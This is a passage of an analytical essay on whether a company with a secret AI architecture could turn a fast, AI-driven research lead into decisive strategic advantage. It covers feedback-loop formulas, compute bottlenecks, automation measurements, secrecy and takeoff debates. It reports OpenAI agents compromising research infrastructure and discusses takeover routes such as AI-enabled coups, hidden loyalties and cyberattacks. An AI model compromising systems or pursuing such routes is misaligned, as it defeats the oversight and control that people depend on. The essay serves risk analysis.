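Here a is the percentage by which models become more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient, b is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The value of c is small if ideas quickly get harder to find. If the product abc is 1.2, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 12%, then about 14%, and so on. If the product is 0.6, the same improvement leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and the gains shrink toward zero.

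Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. According to Cunningham and his co-authors, the historical record that Eth and Davidson studied does not show software progress accelerating through its own past improvements alone. To accelerate, it would need another source of feedback, which AI systems that do research could supply. Eth was considering systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Each improvement to such a system would expand the company's research workforce as well as improve its product.

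In 2026 Davidson and other economists extended the condition to include revenue. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help make the next models more capable. A company that keeps its best model in-house loses part of this second feedback loop.

Cunningham and his co-authors put rough numbers into the formula. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 15 more points, and assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index as much as a proportional gain in compute. They set c at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. With these numbers, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each additional index point raises research effort by about 15%.

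They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% for each of the 16 points. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers would have needed to work about 12 times as fast to meet the threshold.

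That margin depends on c. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and the other inputs stay the same, c is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, c is lower than 1. The authors also expect b to rise as models improve, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

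The formula has a consequence for leads that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips, but one has better algorithms. If the product is below 1, the developer with worse algorithms improves faster in percentage terms because it has easier ideas left to find, so the gap narrows. If the product is above 1, the leader improves faster and the gap widens without another breakthrough. A secret architecture would therefore start a lead that grows by itself only if the product were above 1. Below 1, a company could still get ahead by adding chips and agents faster than its rivals, but the lead from the architecture alone would fade.

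### Compute and other bottlenecks

The main objection to a rapid acceleration is that researchers need compute as well as ideas. By one estimate, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the speed.

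Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing more code.

Better researchers could get more out of the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, so compute may not set a hard limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute by studying how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Many researchers expect AI to be weakest at judging which experiments to run, but Anthropic has some evidence against that. In its comparison, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

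AI will probably speed up some kinds of research much more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as with the code that runs a model on a chip, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in the design of architectures. Early results fit this prediction. According to Liberty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote routines for the company's Jalapeño chip that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

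Gains of this kind have a limit. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. Similarly, if two necessary steps each take half of the compute, cutting the compute for one to zero only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve becomes the limit.

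A company with a secret architecture could thus use AI to speed up the engineering its design requires, such as low-level routines and memory software, without finding the next architecture much sooner. Rivals could use AI too. A company that learned only a one-line rule could turn it into a working model sooner, and agents could test more candidate designs. In the earlier illustration, the rate of independent rediscovery was 0.6 a year. Doubling it would cut the secret's average life from 7 months to about 5.

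### What the companies have measured

Public tests measure how well models do research tasks, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first version of an index of its own automation. The scale, devised by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did at least a large part of the work in over 90%, but had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working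 at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. There is no standard method for this, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself warned about using AI systems to judge AI-made work. The index also doesn't measure speed. A company could give AI a quarter of its tasks and still wait just as long for its experiments.

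Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A May review by METR (2026) gave outsiders reason to doubt such assessments. METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the staff survey in particular for its small sample and its framing, and wrote that the argument did not account for the chance of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

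METR has since made its own estimate, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to staff, compute figures and unreleased models' test results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of tests, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. It found that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though it stressed how uncertain that share is.

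The estimate roughly agrees with Anthropic's statement in August. If AI use accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. But compute growth contributes much of ordinary progress, so if that contribution hasn't changed, software must be improving about three times as fast as before to produce a total of 1.9. That is a large increase to get from tools that staff still use mainly as assistants. METR says its estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

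Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are much higher than the measurements. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI had slowed them down. People seem to be poor judges of how much these tools help them.

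OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than that of the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal.

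These figures describe effort, and OpenAI doesn't expect the pace of progress to match them. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' speeds. But if both are getting a substantial boost from their own agents, they are closer to the first row of the table than to the last, and automation would be shortening the leads between them.

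### Using a model before anyone else can

A company has the most to gain from its own model before release, when nobody else can use it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. This is an executive's public remark about product plans, so it is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

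A simple calculation suggests that one unreleased model adds less than that. Suppose the models on sale let every developer work at 1.5 times the old speed, and the leader's new model lets it work at twice the old speed. If the leader keeps the model to itself for three months, it gains 1.5 months of progress at the old speed. Once it sells the model, rivals work as fast as it does again.

The advantage becomes large only if the leader always has a better model in reserve. With the same numbers, a company that stays one model ahead gains six months of progress, measured at the former pace, each year. Liberty thinks the private lead could reproduce itself this way, and notes that OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a "significantly more capable" model only days after Astra's release. Liberty also says, though, that AI techniques spread much faster than chipmaking know-how, so rivals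 may catch up before the gains accumulate.

Safety problems can also interrupt the cycle. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted Astra to more secure environments. Compute use by Astra-class experiments fell by 59% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, but researchers had to do much of that work with weaker models. Such restrictions would slow a company more if it depended on its strongest model for speed.

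### Whether companies would keep such models to themselves

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked whether companies would sell models that could speed up AI research substantially. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models in-house and a fifth expected a public release. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 held the looser expectation that companies and governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

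Those who expected secrecy mostly thought selling the model would help competitors. Ten mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers can't run research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Others worried about distillation, and one thought a company would keep its large model private and sell smaller ones trained on it.

The most common argument on the other side was financial. A start-up founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Seven interviewees thought a government might intervene, and three doubted that any company could keep its advantage, because staff leave, spying occurs and others make the same discoveries independently. One also thought a company would gain more by selling AI to experts in other fields than by trying to automate those fields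 itself.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some participants through personal contacts, so the proportions are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The participants' reasons are more useful, and the companies' behaviour since then is consistent with both sides. OpenAI used Astra internally before selling it, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected customers. So far the leading companies have delayed releasing their strongest models but have not withheld them permanently.

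### Whether an acceleration could stay hidden

A company whose research suddenly sped up might want to hide it, because an announcement could prompt rivals to spend more, attract thieves and lead the government to intervene. Outsiders would see few direct signs, because a data centre full of research agents looks much like one that serves customers. A company can also decline to test a model that it isn't selling, or keep the results to itself.

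Automation would also help keep the secret, because fewer people would need to know it. A company can monitor everything an AI agent does and delete what it remembers, and the agent can't take a job with a competitor. In the earlier illustration, departures among 50 insiders leaked the secret at a rate of 0.5 a year. If agents replaced 40 of them, that rate would fall to 0.1 and the secret's average life would rise from 7 months to about 9. The gain is modest because the secret could still leak in other ways. Agents aren't perfectly secure either, as OpenAI found in July.

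Keeping the acceleration secret would be harder than keeping the design secret. The company would still have to raise money. It could sell weaker models, but its public products would stop improving while its spending on chips kept rising, and people who track both might notice. Employees would also have a stronger reason to speak out about a sudden acceleration than about an ordinary trade secret, though outsiders might dismiss their warnings as more hype.

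Companies have recently disclosed more about their pace than they had to. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, and OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI. Neither has to keep disclosing, and a company that saw its lead growing would have a new reason to stop.

The METR study was only partly disclosed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. Outsiders therefore know roughly how fast Anthropic is moving but very little about why. METR's estimate leaves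 about a fifth of the speed-up to causes other than AI use. A better architecture could be among them, but outsiders could not tell from the public accounts of the study.

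## From a technical lead to decisive strategic advantage

A company with a secret design and a growing lead would still only be a company with better products. To gain power over others, it would have to get far enough ahead before anyone caught up, and prevail over the people who control armies, chip factories and courts.

### Takeoff speed against the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. By this he means the power to dominate the world completely. He compares the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the leading project's lead over the next. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lead is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If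 the takeoff lasts decades, many projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

A secret architecture that gave a tenfold gain would widen the gap by about 10 months. Those extra months would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if the takeoff lasted six weeks, but much too few if it lasted ten years. The architecture would also shorten the takeoff if it carried AI past human level, but much less so if it only saved compute.

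The atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb, as Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The delay was probably due more to factories than to secrecy, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce. A rival AI company that learned a secret architecture would already have most of the chips it needed.

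It is also unclear whether the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing, and could have overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

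An AI developer is a small group of this kind. One estimate in the same discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. The increase would bring the team's output to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. A developer that spent $50 billion a year would need a 200-fold increase to reach the same figure. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would raise its productivity less than tenfold, because it makes training cheaper without making the company's other work ten times as productive.

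Another reader objected that the team would not need to match the whole economy, since overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking theirs. He made an exception for cases where the resources that matter change suddenly. If AI research went quickly from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

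### Whether one project can outrun the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and their posts were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else. According to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, it could then produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson expected gradual progress with many contributors.

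They also disagreed about architecture. Hanson admired Cyc, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer a huge store of everyday knowledge. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson's account of what Lenat had learned from an earlier program: "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little." If that were true, a secret design would give a developer little advantage, because knowledge comes from many places and no single team can keep it to itself.

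Events since 2008 partly support each of them. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM shows that a general design can matter a great deal, and language models learned from ordinary text what Lenat's team had tried to write down by hand. But the advance did not stay with one team, and compute has explained far more of the differences between leading models than private methods have.

Paul Christiano took up the gradual position in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military strength as the better one would. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year,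 several times the usual rate. By the time any developer built a superintelligence, its rivals would have strong AI too.

Yudkowsky answered that small changes to a design can have large effects. A nuclear pile in which each fission causes 0.999 further fissions dies out, while one with 1.001 runs away. He also cited the transformer and AlphaFold 2 as examples of the "secret sauce" that Christiano considered historically rare.

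Christiano's argument rules out a dominant company only if somebody else owns the slightly worse version. That is normally likely, because many companies train similar models and each can see what the others sell. But if the new abilities came from a hidden architecture, the slightly worse versions might all be earlier experiments inside the same company. Progress would then look smooth to its staff but sudden to everyone else. This is more plausible if the architecture's benefit grows with compute, because it would look unpromising in outsiders' small tests.

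Money pulls the other way. A company with a half-finished version of such a system could earn a great deal by selling it, and Christiano expects developers to take those profits. Large jumps are also uncommon. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological discontinuities low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

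### Hoarded ideas and the lead in months

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view that AI progress would be gradual, but argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He claimed that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress in the AI era were 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

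To explain how a project could get that far ahead, he imagined many projects that each discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything public, so the one with the largest hoard is ahead, even though the others together discover far more. He expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. He also thought investors would support a leading project for about five years without profits. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

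Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 more ideas than its rival, and each project gains access to 100 new ones a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the pace then rises to 1,000 a year and nearly all the new ideas are public, the leader may add only 10 to its advantage in the next year. At the new pace, its 110 extra ideas amount to a lead of 40 days.

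If every project hoards everything, a lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they remain three seconds apart.

The lag formula behaves like his corrected model, and together they give the efficiency gain a secret architecture would need. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a three-year lead takes a gain of 15³, or about 3,400×. If progress then became ten times as fast, the necessary lead would shrink to 0.3 years by Kokotajlo's rule, but a given gain would also provide a lead only a tenth as long, so the company would still need 3,400×. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM reaches that level only if the fitted curves hold at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 40 million times beyond the largest experiments. This calculation assumes, as a guess, that Kokotajlo's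 three years applies to today's pace.

His point about leaks still holds after the correction. In the earlier illustration, a secret lasted 7 months on average, with rediscovery ending it at a rate of 0.6 a year and everything else at a rate of 1.1. If research became ten times as fast, rediscovery might speed up to 6 a year while staff moves and theft stayed as they were. The secret would then last less than 2 months, but researchers would make as much progress in that time as they now make in 17 months. Kokotajlo agrees that this would help a leader, but is unsure whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead. He still thinks a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

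### A design that changes everything

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that architecture has improved language models much since 2018, expects a very different design to replace them. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that a fairly simple learning method underlies human intelligence and that language models lack it. His evidence is that a single brain design, small enough to describe in the genome, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets without itself changing.

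He guesses that a system using this method could be trained to human level, and run, with the computing power of one consumer graphics card, about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work, and perhaps none. That might happen in two years, or within a single training run, and the builders might never get round to selling the system. He thinks it would be hard to keep the resulting AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

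The lag formula gives a lead of about 31 months for a thousandfold saving. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that language models will never reach the same abilities, however much compute they get. If he is right, rivals would have to find the new method or steal it.

He estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance reject his premise and expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He admits that overlooked ideas with enormous value are rare, though he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. The brain shows that a powerful learning method exists, but it is much weaker evidence for his figures for compute and labour, which rest on his own opinions about how the brain works.

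A company would also struggle to keep a lasting lead in Byrnes's scenario. If a graphics card is enough, tens of thousands of people could train such a system once they knew how. He expects the crucial work to come from researchers who test small models and publish the results. The company's lead would depend entirely on secrecy, because having more chips would not protect it.

### What a better model does not provide

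Short of Byrnes's scenario, a company with the best model would need many things that other people control.

| What control over others requires | What a better design contributes | Who can refuse the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More work from each chip | Chip makers, data-centre owners, governments that license exports |
| Money | A better product to sell | Investors and customers |
| Access to machines and institutions | More capable software | Customers, network operators and regulators |
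| Physical force | Plans, weapon designs, cyberattacks | Armies, especially those with nuclear weapons |
| Freedom to act | Advice and persuasion | Courts, police and legislatures |

The obstacles to decisive strategic advantage depend on the route. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how someone might use AI to take over, recommends asking of each route what materials it takes, who could use it, how long they would need control of the AI, and what could stop them. Nuclear weapons need special metals and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A cyberattack is therefore the most plausible weapon for a private company acting alone. A successful one could do great damage, but turning that damage into lasting control would take much longer, and the victims would fight back.

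Governments can also take the advantage for themselves by ordering a company to hand over its model, restricting its exports or putting officials in its offices. A government that did this could combine the design with its own army, budget and legal authority. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, examines how AI could affect military force, the resources behind national power and a state's ability to understand events. A state already has all three, while a company would have to build or capture most of them.

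Christiano makes the same distinction in a comment that Kokotajlo quotes. He agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could.

### Taking over a state from inside

Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight its government. He imagines the company gaining control through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, perhaps with some illegal help. He usually assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company.

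*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines related dangers. People who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. AI systems that could do those jobs would weaken this protection. The report's main concerns are AI that obeys one leader, AI with hidden loyalties built in by its developer, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems.

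A secret architecture would contribute most directly to exclusive access. It would also make hidden loyalties more dangerous, because an army or ministry that wanted the best model would have only one supplier. But the developer would have to let these outside institutions use its systems. A careful government would insist on inspecting the systems first, though a rushed government, or one whose leader was part of the plan, might not.

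Capturing a state requires a smaller technical lead than conquering the world, since the company could use the state's existing power. But whoever captured it would still face other countries, and could dominate the world this way only if the state itself were far ahead of them.

### Rivals who notice the lead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems about to give that rival dominance. The saboteurs would probably start covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and could go on to bomb the power stations or computers the project relies on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks already discourages countries from trying to get ahead alone.

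The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect the lead in advance. Suppose intelligence services watch for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer with a tenfold efficiency gain could get the same effective compute from a run of 10²⁶ and stay below that threshold. In Byrnes's scenario, there would be almost nothing to watch. Secrecy therefore protects the developer from sabotage as well as imitation, until it does something that reveals its new abilities.

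Rivals could also respond to a lead that does not exist. Zilan Qian described how people in Washington suspect China of a secret advantage that no test can rule out. If governments find a secret breakthrough plausible, a rumour may lead them to attack, steal more aggressively or speed up their own projects. A company that hides an ordinary 1.2× improvement would face some of the same danger.

### Spending the lead on caution

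A developer that is ahead can use its lead to press its advantage or to make its systems safer. For safety, it can pause to test a model, or accept a design that is easier to control but needs more compute. At the usual growth of 15× a year, a tenfold gain gives a lead of about ten months. A six-month pause would use more than half of that lead, and safety measures that doubled the compute needed for a given ability would use about three months of it.

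Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers what happens to this margin when developers publish. He treats openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, abilities and goals separately, and judges that more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, sharing safety methods looks good for everyone, but sharing code and science could bring competitors so close that nobody could use a time-consuming safety method and still win. If the holder of a tenfold gain published its design and its lead fell from ten months to two, the same six-month pause would put it four months behind.

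A developer with a secret lead could use the time to be careful, but it could also use it to stop others from catching up. Kokotajlo suggested that a well-intentioned project could refrain from taking over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Other governments might see little difference between the two, because either way they would have to trust whoever controlled the strongest AI.

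Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown near superintelligence would require excellent secrecy and one group far ahead that was willing to give up its lead. He expects such a slowdown to gain months at best. The delay is also risky because the secret can leak while the group is testing. While outsiders cannot study the model, the invented rates used earlier for how rivals get the design add up to 1.5 a year instead of 1.7, which leaves a 47% chance that no rival has it after six months.

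Events in 2026 suggest that one company's caution lasts about as long as its lead. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model within a few weeks. OpenAI's own training pause that summer lasted two weeks. Neither company had a year's lead, so these events don't show what either would do with one.

Kokotajlo has since co-written "AI 2040", a proposal for delaying superintelligence that relies on openness. The host of a Lawfare podcast about the proposal describes a future in which the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding. A secret architecture would violate such an agreement, and the violation would be hard to detect if the design needed little compute.

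### Multiplying the links

A secret design leads to decisive strategic advantage only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. The values below are invented, except those in the first row, which roughly follow the earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% chance each year of another transformer-sized change. Each later probability assumes the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
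|---|---|---|---|
| Some developer finds a transformer-sized gain within five years | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| It keeps the design secret and unmatched for a year | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| The lead gives it the means to overpower everyone else | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| No government or rival stops it first | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 0.004% | 0.18% | 4.8% |

The results differ by a factor of more than 1,000, although few of the individual values look absurd. The third step has the widest range, from 2% to 40%, and the least evidence.

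Multiplying average probabilities can also give an answer that is much too low, because the chance of success at each step depends on how powerful the new design is. A design as powerful as Byrnes expects would be harder to match, more useful for gaining power and harder to stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next big discovery is that powerful. If it is, each of the three later steps has an 80% chance of success, and if not, each has a 10% chance. The average chance for each step is 17%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.5%. The correct chance that all three succeed is 5.2%, about ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the design is powerful.
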